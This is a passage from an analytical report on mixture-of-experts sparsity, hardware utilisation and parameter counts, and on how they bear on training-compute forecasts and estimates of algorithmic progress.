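The predicted loss keeps falling as sparsity rises to 98.5%, the highest level the team considered and slightly above the 98.1% of its sparsest run. Like the earlier laws, this one predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest model available when FLOPs are the only limit. These optimal models train on roughly 90 to 470 tokens per active parameter, but no run used in the fit went above 70. The predicted loss still falls with sparsity when the ratio is held at 70, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on extrapolating to higher ratios.

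The team then applied a hardware limit of four nodes (32 B200 chips) for five days. At peak speed, the chips could perform 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs in that time, so a model needs an MFU of at least 10.6% to complete its 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training. Models sparser than 96% fall below that.

When each model gets only the tokens it could process in the five days, the lowest predicted loss moves from the edge of the sparsity range to a point inside it, where the loss is 0.031 lower than at the edge. The paper does not give the sparsity at that point. By the fitted law, lowering the loss by 0.031 would otherwise take about 50% more compute. But both losses are predictions, and the team did not train the two models to compare them.

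A larger search, for 256 chips over 20 days, shows the same tradeoff. The best model had 14.5 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 95.6% and a predicted MFU of 12.4%. A denser alternative with wider experts could do 58% more useful arithmetic in the same time, but its predicted loss was higher, so maximising utilisation, like maximising sparsity, does not give the lowest predicted loss. Across a range of cluster sizes and training times, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%, with no clear trend.

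These results depend on how well MOSAIC predicts MFU. It builds its estimates from measured speeds of individual operations, such as matrix multiplications and exchanges between chips, then searches for the best way to divide the model among the chips. In tests on models with 0.7, 5.4 and 18 billion active parameters, the average error was between 9% and 13%. Dividing the work differently changed a single model's measured MFU by up to a factor of 3.1, so a poor division can lose more efficiency than a poor choice of sparsity.

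The team also trained four models chosen from MOSAIC's ranking for a cluster of 64 chips. Each trained on more than 200 billion tokens. The last two rows give MFU relative to run 4, the fastest:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 250 billion | 126 billion | 66 billion | 66 billion |
| Active parameters | 8.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 8.5 billion | 7.3 billion |
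| Sparsity | 96.6% | 95.6% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| G (higher means narrower experts) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Predicted relative MFU | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Measured relative MFU | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

MOSAIC correctly ranked the four models by MFU. The loss comparison also changed as predicted when measured by hardware time instead of FLOPs. For the same FLOPs, run 2 had a lower loss than run 1 for most of training, although the two curves nearly met at the end. For the same hardware time, run 1's loss fell below run 2's much earlier, because run 2's narrow experts used the chips less efficiently.

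This is good evidence that the best model by FLOPs can differ from the best by hardware time. It is weak evidence for the claim about sparsity, because run 1, the winner on hardware time, was the sparser of the two. The comparison mainly shows the extra hardware time that narrow experts need. None of the four models came close to 98.5% sparsity, where MOSAIC predicts that the hardware penalty outweighs the gain.

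The measured speeds also suggest that MOSAIC overestimates the penalty. It predicted that run 1 would have 40% lower MFU than run 4, but the actual gap was 16%. If it also overestimates the penalty for even sparser models, the best sparsity is higher than it calculates.

Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used fairly basic training software and left out newer tools for faster communication, which could speed up sparse models and narrow experts. The model recommended for 256 chips needs about 150 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the law. Most of the law's coefficients are uncertain, since different combinations fit the data almost equally well, and the search doesn't account for this uncertainty. The team is more confident in the ranking of models than in any particular design. MOSAIC covers only training, so a developer who expects heavy use would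 still have to add the cost of serving the model.

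## What can a forecaster read from rising parameter counts?

A forecaster can infer from a rising total parameter count that developers expect to have the memory to store and serve bigger models. The total is a poor guide to training compute, which depends on active parameters and training tokens. For example, Kimi K3 (2026) stores sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 (2020) but uses about 40% fewer for each token.

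### Ten models since 2020

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Activation ratio | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.57 trillion | about 1.6 billion | 0.1% | at most 8 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 (outside estimates) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | about 275 billion | 15% | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
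| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
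| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | – |

The developers disclosed all of these sizes except GPT-4's. The GPT-4 total comes from Erdil's post for Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Kimi K2, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives those for Kimi K3. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from *Eight Trillion: Liang Wenfeng Joins the Race for Size* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The source for Ergo is ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

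For GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, using the developers' token counts of 300 billion, 14.8 trillion and 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At the chip's peak speed, that would allow about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the compute figure implies that the run achieved about a third of peak speed, which is plausible.

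Mistral's training compute has to be estimated from the hardware alone. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports roughly two months of training on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The table's estimate assumes 60 days, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second per chip, and 30% utilisation, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

Mistral Large 4 probably took about five times as much compute to train as Kimi K2, though the two have nearly the same total parameter count. Kimi K2 has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took slightly less compute to train.

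Published parameter counts can also mislead. The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the model has about 47 billion because its eight experts share one set of attention and embedding weights (Deng 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). In LongCat Flash Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, about 31 billion of the 68.5 billion parameters sit in a lookup table indexed by short runs of tokens, according to the data notes of *MoE Model Sparsity*, an online chart of released models. The larger LongCat Flash includes experts that do no computation, so its active parameter count varies from token to token.

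### GPT-3 and Switch-C

Total parameter counts rose ninefold in the eight months from GPT-3 to Google's Switch-C in January 2021. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth would have predicted models with 14 trillion parameters by September 2021, more than in the largest plans reported in 2026.

Switch-C has more parameters than GPT-3 but uses about 200 times less compute per token. GPT-3 does about 350 billion FLOPs per token in a forward pass. Switch-C has 2,048 experts in each expert layer but uses only one for each token, and it does about 890 billion FLOPs for a whole sequence of 512 tokens, or 1.7 billion per token.

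Training compute fell too, though by less. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated 8.2 × 10²² FLOPs, about a quarter of GPT-3's total, by multiplying the chips' running time by their measured speed. This method counts everything the chips did, probably including arithmetic for sorting tokens between experts, so the useful compute was lower.

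The evidence on ability doesn't suggest a ninefold leap either. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) compared its largest models with T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion parameters, and reported a fourfold speed-up in pretraining. This is a real gain, but T5-XXL is a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. On the SQuAD reading comprehension test, Switch-C scored 87.7, while Switch-XXL, with a quarter of the total parameters but about seven times the arithmetic per token, scored 89.6.

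No direct test settles how Switch-C compares with GPT-3, because Google trained Switch-C to fill gaps in text and then tuned it for each task. The square-root rule would make Switch-C equivalent to a dense model of about 50 billion parameters, but the rule has little support at such an extreme ratio of total to active parameters.

### How the two counts drifted apart

GPT-3's total and active parameter counts are the same. Excluding Switch-C and GPT-4, the active count then falls to 39 billion in 2024 and 33 billion in mid-2025. Over the same period, the total falls slightly with Mixtral, then rises past a trillion by Kimi K2, which has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones.

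Most of that gap opened between April 2024 and July 2025, and it hasn't widened since. Total parameters are 33 times active parameters in DeepSeek V4-Pro, 27 times in Kimi K3 and about 20 times in Mistral Large 4 and Ergo. *MoE Model Sparsity* describes a trend towards lower activation ratios, but its notes date from early 2026, before these four models came out.

Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than Kimi K2 does (16 of 896, or 1.8%, against 8 of 384, or 2.1%), but a slightly larger share of its parameters (3.7% against 3.1%). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, 2.7 times as many as K2, and 3.2 times as many active parameters. Each token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic, which a forecaster could not infer from the total alone.

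Other developers have raised only the total parameter count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. It has 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but the active parameter count stayed at 33 billion. Training the two versions on the same text would take nearly the same compute.

When a developer publishes only a total parameter count, a forecaster can roughly estimate the active count from the share that recent models use. A.X K2 uses 4.8% of its parameters per token, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of 375 billion, or 6.1%. Together with the 2026 models in the table, these give a range of about 3% to 6%. TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) gives only a total for Qwen3.8, so the model might use 70 to 150 billion parameters per token. The range only reflects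 current design choices, and Baidu's ERNIE 5 already falls below it, with under 3% of its 2.4 trillion parameters active.

### Did frontier models stop shrinking?

In December 2024, Erdil argued that the leading models had become much smaller since GPT-4. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The best open models at the time, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion), were dense.

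His main explanation was demand, because smaller models cost less to run, which matters more once millions of people use them. Developers had also switched from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, and they were using large models to train small ones. Models that write out long reasoning made cheap, fast tokens even more valuable, and synthetic training data let companies use more compute without adding parameters.

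Erdil expected the shrinking to end, because the change in scaling laws could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so abruptly again. Better hardware would also make larger models affordable. He made two forecasts:

- an 80% chance that most of the next generation, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4
- a 60% chance that model sizes would then grow by less than a factor of ten over the following three years

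The first forecast can't be scored directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, the successors he had in mind. Models with published sizes started growing sooner than he might have expected. DeepSeek-V3 came out the same month as the forecast, with five times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2. But these models took longer to pass GPT-4's presumed size. ERNIE 5 did so when Baidu announced it in 2025, and Kimi K3 became the first model in the table to do so in July 2026.

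The second forecast stays open until about 2028. If the next generation was roughly as large as GPT-4, a tenfold increase would mean about 18 trillion parameters. The largest plans reported so far are for 10 trillion.

Whether models have stopped shrinking also depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Erdil compares the total for a sparse model, GPT-4, with the totals for dense ones. If the estimates for GPT-4 are right, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open dense model he mentions, has less than a quarter of GPT-4's total parameters but almost 50% more active ones. Total parameters matter a great deal for serving costs, which Erdil was writing about. But compute per token declined less than the totals did, at least among open models.

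Since then, almost all of the recovery has been in total parameter counts. No model in the table from 2024 onwards uses as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did, and Kimi K3 uses about a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Plans for 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Three Chinese companies have, by press accounts or their own, set out to build much larger models:

| Developer | Size | Where it first appeared | Basis |
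|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | over 5 trillion, then up to 10 trillion | LatePost, 6 August 2026; *Financial Times*, 7 August | unnamed people |
| Alibaba | 5 to 10 trillion | the company's own conference, 22 September 2026 | public roadmap |
| DeepSeek | 8 trillion | The Information, September 2026 | remarks to investors |

Reports differ on whether ByteDance has begun training its multi-trillion-parameter model. LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, reported that the company was still discussing the model and might never release it, in an article Wallstreetcn republished as *ByteDance Discusses Training a Model with over 5 Trillion Parameters*. A day later, the *Financial Times* reported that pretraining was already under way. Ifeng's *ByteDance Trains a 10-Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) attributes the *Financial Times* account to three people and reports that the model's exact size won't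 be known until a later stage. Reuters could not verify the story, and ByteDance did not immediately respond, according to the Reuters version in The Standard, *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*.

Alibaba's plan is better sourced because chief executive Eddie Wu announced it himself, as The Jakarta Post's *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026) reports. The company's press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), gives the range of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters for the future Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series. Qwen 4 was in training at the time.

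DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company was training a 2-trillion-parameter model and planned one with 8 trillion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026). Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* reports a prediction that most leading Chinese models will have 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027, but the prediction comes from one unnamed analyst cited in *Shanghai Securities News*.

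None of these accounts gives an active parameter count, so the compute could fall anywhere in a wide range. At 3% to 6% active, an 8-trillion-parameter model would use 240 to 480 billion parameters per token, five to ten times as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek instead kept V4-Pro's active count of 49 billion, the arithmetic per token would hardly change. Differences in the number of training tokens could widen the range further.

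The memory requirement is easier to work out. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model alone fill the memory of 125 H100s. If ByteDance and Alibaba go ahead, they presumably expect to have large groups of well-connected chips and enough users to keep the experts in use. These plans are therefore better evidence about serving hardware than about the next jump in ability.

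### Parameter counts and the human brain

Comparisons with the brain give parameter counts some of their appeal to forecasters. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy. Its central method works in five steps:

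1. Estimate the brain's computation. Joseph Carlsmith, in a companion report, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second and thought 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough.
2. Adjust for AI systems being less efficient than the brain, which raised Cotra's central estimate to about 10¹⁶.
3. Convert this arithmetic into a parameter count, using the ratio seen in existing neural networks.
4. Estimate how much training data a model with that many parameters needs. Cotra assumed that it grows roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.8.
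5. Multiply the data by the compute needed to process it.

The first three steps concern arithmetic, so the relevant count is active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion of these, so at ten tokens per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, it does about 2 × 10¹² FLOPs per second, roughly 500 times less than 10¹⁵. Using the total parameter count would make the gap look like a factor of only 18, because it would include arithmetic the model never does.

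Active parameters are also the better choice for step 4, though less clearly. In the scaling laws covered earlier, sparse models do best with 2 to 4.5 times as many training tokens per active parameter as dense models at the budgets compared. Using total parameters for a model with Kimi K3's proportions would multiply the data estimate by about 14 (27 to the power 0.8), which is a much larger error.

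The brain's counterpart to total parameters is its synapses, the connections between neurons whose strengths change as we learn. Carlsmith put their number at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so a model with 10 trillion parameters is 10 to 100 times smaller than the brain by this measure. A synapse carries a signal only about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so the brain, like a sparse model, stores far more than it uses at any moment. But Cotra's argument doesn't imply that a model becomes transformative when its parameter count reaches the number of synapses. A forecaster who predicts a date by extrapolating total parameters to 10¹⁴ is making a different argument, which has much less support.

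One of Cotra's other anchors does start from stored information, setting the parameter count to roughly the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, while keeping the estimate of the brain's computation. Such a model would reuse a small set of weights many times, as looped models do, which is the opposite of a mixture of experts. Her two remaining anchors, a human lifetime of learning and the whole of evolution, don't require a parameter count.

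### Guessing the size of closed models

Anthropic does not disclose its models' parameter counts. The *Financial Times* cites industry estimates of about 8 trillion for Claude Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, and Huxiu mentions online talk that GPT-6 Astra is in the 10-trillion class. Neither gives a method, so a forecaster can't tell how far off the figures might be.

Erdil made his estimates for 2024 by modelling how fast, and at what cost, GPT-4 and smaller versions of it could generate text on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second for $30. He concluded that GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to run that fast at a profit, but thought this result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

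Amazon has published Ergo's size, so the model can be used to test how well such reasoning carries over. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reprints the company's figures of over 400 tokens per second and $3 per million output tokens. Someone using GPT-4o as the reference would guess from these that Ergo has well under 200 billion parameters, but it has 1.1 trillion in total.

The miss is understandable because Ergo runs on Amazon's own newer chips and has a lower activation ratio than GPT-4 is thought to have. Its 4-bit version also takes up 626 gigabytes instead of 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits, so there is less to read from memory. With an additional chip designed for generating text, it reaches 2,200 tokens per second. Speed is therefore informative only when the forecaster knows the hardware and the number format, and outsiders usually know neither for closed models.

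Prices are weaker evidence of a model's size because they can change when the model doesn't. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 per million output tokens until 30 November and $20 afterwards, with no change in the model. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 and generates text up to 30% faster, which could reflect a smaller model, better software, newer chips or a lower profit margin. TecAdmin also describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also shared an underlying model, the estimates of 8 and 5 trillion parameters can't both be right.

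A third approach estimates a closed model's size from its factual recall. The forecaster tests many models on obscure facts, fits a curve of scores against total parameters for the open models, and reads the closed model's size off the curve. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, although it used under 9% of its parameters for each token. Recall should therefore track total parameters much better than speed does.

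Capacity is only an upper limit on what a model has learned. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, longer training alone nearly doubled one model's TriviaQA score. A curve fitted to dense models would have underestimated the size of Meta's largest memory model by a factor of about 20. Closed models may also look facts up online or decline to answer when unsure, and a company can train a small model on a large one's answers.

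Recall is probably the best of the three methods for estimating total parameters, provided the reference models are about as sparse as the closed model and were trained on similar amounts of text. It gives almost no information about active parameters, so none of these methods can estimate the training compute of a model like Mythos 5.

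## How does sparsity change forecasts built on training compute?

Switching from dense to sparse models raises a forecast once, by the equivalent of about a year of growth in training compute. If the compute multiplier also rises with scale, that increase adds roughly 10% a year afterward. Both gains count as algorithmic progress. A long-range forecast depends more on whether compute keeps growing and whether developers can find enough text to train on.

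### Counting the gain once

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms in a single number, effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed for the same performance with the algorithms of a chosen starting year. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast multiplies projected spending by the number of FLOPs a dollar buys, which gives physical training compute, and then multiplies that by an index of algorithmic progress. In the model, transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) becomes possible once effective compute exceeds an estimated requirement.

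A mixture-of-experts model affects both factors. Its physical compute is 6NₐD, which counts only active parameters. Its advantage over a dense model with the same training FLOPs is the compute multiplier, which belongs in the index of algorithmic progress. The total parameter count does not enter the calculation separately, because the multiplier already includes any effect of the idle experts on the loss.

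The table gives four figures for Trinity Large, which has 12 billion of its 400 billion parameters active and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The table uses an assumed multiplier of 7, the value measured for Ling-mini-beta.

| Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Active parameters (physical compute) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Active parameters, times 7 (effective compute) | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total parameters | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
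| Total parameters, times 7 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

The last figure counts the idle experts twice and is 33 times too high. The third figure is also wrong, and in a historical dataset it would cause the opposite error, because Trinity Large would appear to have used almost five times as much compute as a dense model of equal quality. An analyst would then conclude that algorithms had got worse.

A forecaster can also count sparsity twice without using parameter counts. Extrapolating the historical rate of algorithmic progress assumes that new improvements will keep arriving at the same pace. Sparsity is one of those improvements, so adding a separate multiplier for it inflates the forecast.

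### What the gain is worth in time

Suppose that physical compute grows fivefold a year. A one-off sixfold gain then equals

log 6 / log 5 = 1.11 years

or about 13 months of growth.

In the headline figures of Krajewski and colleagues, the multiplier rises with compute, from 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 40 at 10²⁵. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it covers that range in 7.2 years, so the multiplier grows by about 10% a year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5.5 a year instead of 5, and a hundredfold increase arrives about two months sooner.

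Both results depend on how fast compute grows. Nesov's forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates that the compute of the largest training systems is growing by a factor of 3.55 a year. It projects that this factor will fall to 1.4 around the end of the decade, when spending can't rise much further and only cheaper hardware adds compute.

| Growth in compute per year | A one-off sixfold gain equals | A rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude adds |
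|---|---|---|
| 5× | 13 months | 10% a year |
| 3.55× | 17 months | 8% a year |
| 1.4× | 5.3 years | 2% a year |

When training compute grows slowly, a one-off efficiency gain from sparsity is worth years of hardware progress, but an efficiency multiplier that rises with compute adds very little because it rises slowly too.

These conversions are in FLOPs. If the fivefold growth is in chips or spending instead, the lower utilisation of sparse models reduces the gain. In the earlier example of 30% against 40% utilisation, a sixfold gain shrinks to 4.5-fold, which is worth 11 months of growth.

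### A steady trend or a few large steps

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of the dense scaling law in which a model's size and data both count for more the later it appeared:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′ (Y − Y₀))

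Y is the publication year and Y₀ a reference year. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating roughly this pace from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, on top of about a millionfold increase in physical compute.

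The researchers had not observed a gain as large as 22,000 anywhere in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help only at large scale. They also noted that their formula came from dense transformers and that later architectures might follow different laws.

Their formula makes progress depend only on the date. But models also got bigger over the same years, so an algorithm that works better at large scale would look like a series of new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The loss above its floor fell as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing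 four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed its exponent.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | How it varies with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | grows |
| Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | grows at large budgets |
| Everything else, including MoE | 2.6× | treated as constant |
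| All together | 3,360× | |

That is about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues estimated 2.8×. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

The total is extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The conclusion that a few scale-dependent steps dominate is much less sensitive to these changes than the total is.

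This account includes sparsity only through the placeholder of 2, which makes up most of the 2.6. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800, still only a little over half of the 22,000. The fine-grained designs behind the higher estimates mostly date from 2024 onwards, so 2 may be fair for the period studied, but it is too low for a forecast that starts in 2026.

The experiments also give a reason not to multiply published gains together. The gains from the four later improvements to the transformer, measured one at a time, multiply to a combined gain of 3.55, but applying all four together gave a gain of 1.33. Nobody has run the same test to measure how much of the MoE gain overlaps with the gains from other recent changes.

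The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the reference model. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the efficiency of MoE transformers trained with ever more compute appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with dense transformers, it doesn't grow at all, because the team assumes a constant multiplier of 2. If that multiplier instead rose by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, as Tian's law implies for models with one expert in 32 active, efficiency relative to dense transformers would grow by about 15% a year at the team's rate of compute growth. A forecaster therefore has to measure past and future progress against the same reference, because a rate measured against LSTMs is a poor guide to how fast today's models will improve on each other.

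### Which advances need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones mainly benefit large models and do little for small ones, or even harm them. The paper puts the transformer and mixture-of-experts (MoE) in the compute-dependent group and estimates a gain of 7 to 11 for MoE.

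Both ends of that range need careful interpretation. The 7 is the training speed-up Google reported for a Switch Transformer over a dense model with equal FLOPs per token. The 11 is the ratio of chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B to those for DeepSeek-V3 (30.8 million to 2.8 million). The two projects also differ in hardware, data and many other design choices, so the ratio is a rough comparison of whole projects.

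The team's own experiments did not include MoE. They used GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly compute-dependent changes to attention had gains of 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model, and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one. The increase fits that classification, but gains below 1 mean that both changes still made training less efficient. The combined gain from three compute-independent changes fell from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such gains don't depend on scale.

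MoE doesn't fit the compute-dependent group very well. Its multiplier may grow, but the scaling laws from earlier sections put it between 2.6 and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, depending on the law and the sparsity. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much computation in about three days. Managing hundreds of experts across a large cluster does require such a cluster, as Sanderson and colleagues argue, but researchers don't need one to discover that sparsity helps.

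The difference affects who can make progress. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would slow any attempt to improve AI through software alone. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies such scenarios, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are now fewer runs near the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get. For sparsity, the evidence favours Davidson's view, since academic groups and small teams worked out much of its scaling behaviour on modest budgets.

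### If compute stopped growing

A Forethought essay argues that scale-dependent algorithms could move forecasts in either direction if total compute stays constant. Compute could stay constant because governments cap it or because AI systems improve their own software faster than anyone can build data centres.

The argument for slower progress is that if much of the measured progress came from old algorithms improving with scale, there would have been less of it without the growth in compute, and progress should be slower in a future without that growth. The essay's figures differ from those in the current version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. In the essay, the gain is 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The paper's total is now 3,360-fold, which implies a doubling time of about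 11 months. According to the paper, the gain could be only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half years.

The argument for faster progress is that each level of compute could make a different set of algorithms worthwhile, so the past may be a poor guide. Researchers working with runs of 10³² FLOPs might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷, and the new set could be larger than the old one. A later discovery can also be worth more, because runs are larger by then.

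Forethought acknowledges that how much progress would slow depends on the level at which compute is frozen. If developers had been able to use 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs for every run since 2012, switching to transformers would have immediately brought the full 352-fold gain, and the total gain by 2023 would still have been 3,360-fold. Freezing compute at a high level removes the gradual growth between discoveries but does not reduce the gains from the discoveries themselves. The low historical rates apply to compute frozen at 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ FLOPs, far below any frontier run today.

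A freeze would stop sparsity's multiplier from growing, but developers would keep the gain they already have. They couldn't get that gain a second time, so a forecast of software-only progress from 2026 should leave out the switch from dense to sparse models, which most leading open developers have already made.

Forethought concludes that caps on training compute would stay effective for longer than people have assumed, and that suppressing algorithmic research while compute keeps growing would work less well. One proposed treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOPs, and its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit after four years could match a run that used 81 times as much compute at the start. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.1 each year, it could match one that used 19 times as much.

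A plan called *AI 2040* lets training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Over that range, the MoE multiplier would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the rate implied by Krajewski's headline figures, or by a factor of 4 at the 26% rate. Restrictions on research can't prevent this gain, because it requires no new discoveries. Both growth rates come from much smaller runs, though, so the size of the effect is a guess.

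### When sparsity stops rising

Sparsity has already produced one misleading trend for forecasters. Under the square-root rule, the multiplier implied by the parameter counts of leading open models rose from 1.9 for Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024 to 5.6 for Kimi K2 in July 2025. That is growth of 2.4× a year, close to the historical rate of all algorithmic progress. The growth did not continue, and the multiplier for Kimi K3, a year later, was 5.2.

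A trend fitted to those fifteen months would therefore combine lasting growth in physical compute with a temporary gain from the falling activation ratio. If physical compute grew fivefold a year, effective compute would appear to grow twelvefold. Once the activation ratio levels off, growth would return to fivefold a year, apart from other improvements and any effect of scale on the multiplier. Continuing the old trend for another four years would require a model with Kimi K2's active parameters to store about a quadrillion parameters in total. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of nearly 14,000 H100s.

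The square-root rule is rough, and closed models may have become sparse earlier or later than open ones. But other evidence also suggests that little of this gain is left. Under Tian's law at 10²² FLOPs, even unlimited sparsity would only double the multiplier of a model with one expert in 32 active. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling equals about five months of growth. The hardware costs covered earlier would probably stop developers well before reaching that doubling.

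A forecast can allow for this by giving the gain a ceiling. Epoch AI's model does this for algorithmic progress as a whole, with the function

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

where v is the gain the trend predicts and l is the limit. For small v the function follows the trend. When the trend reaches half the limit, the capped gain is 39% of the limit, and when the trend reaches the limit itself, the capped gain is 63%. Because sparsity is so much closer to its limit than algorithms in general are likely to be, it makes sense to give it a separate and lower ceiling.

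### When the text runs short

A compute-optimal run needs more text as its budget grows, and sparse models may need more than dense ones. With r training tokens per active parameter, the compute formula gives

D = √(C × r / 6)

Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta found for its dense Llama 3 models at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Reading the plots of Abnar and colleagues, he multiplies this by 3 for models with one expert in eight active and by 6 for one in 32:

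| Training FLOPs | Dense (r = 40) | 1 in 8 active (r = 120) | 1 in 32 active (r = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
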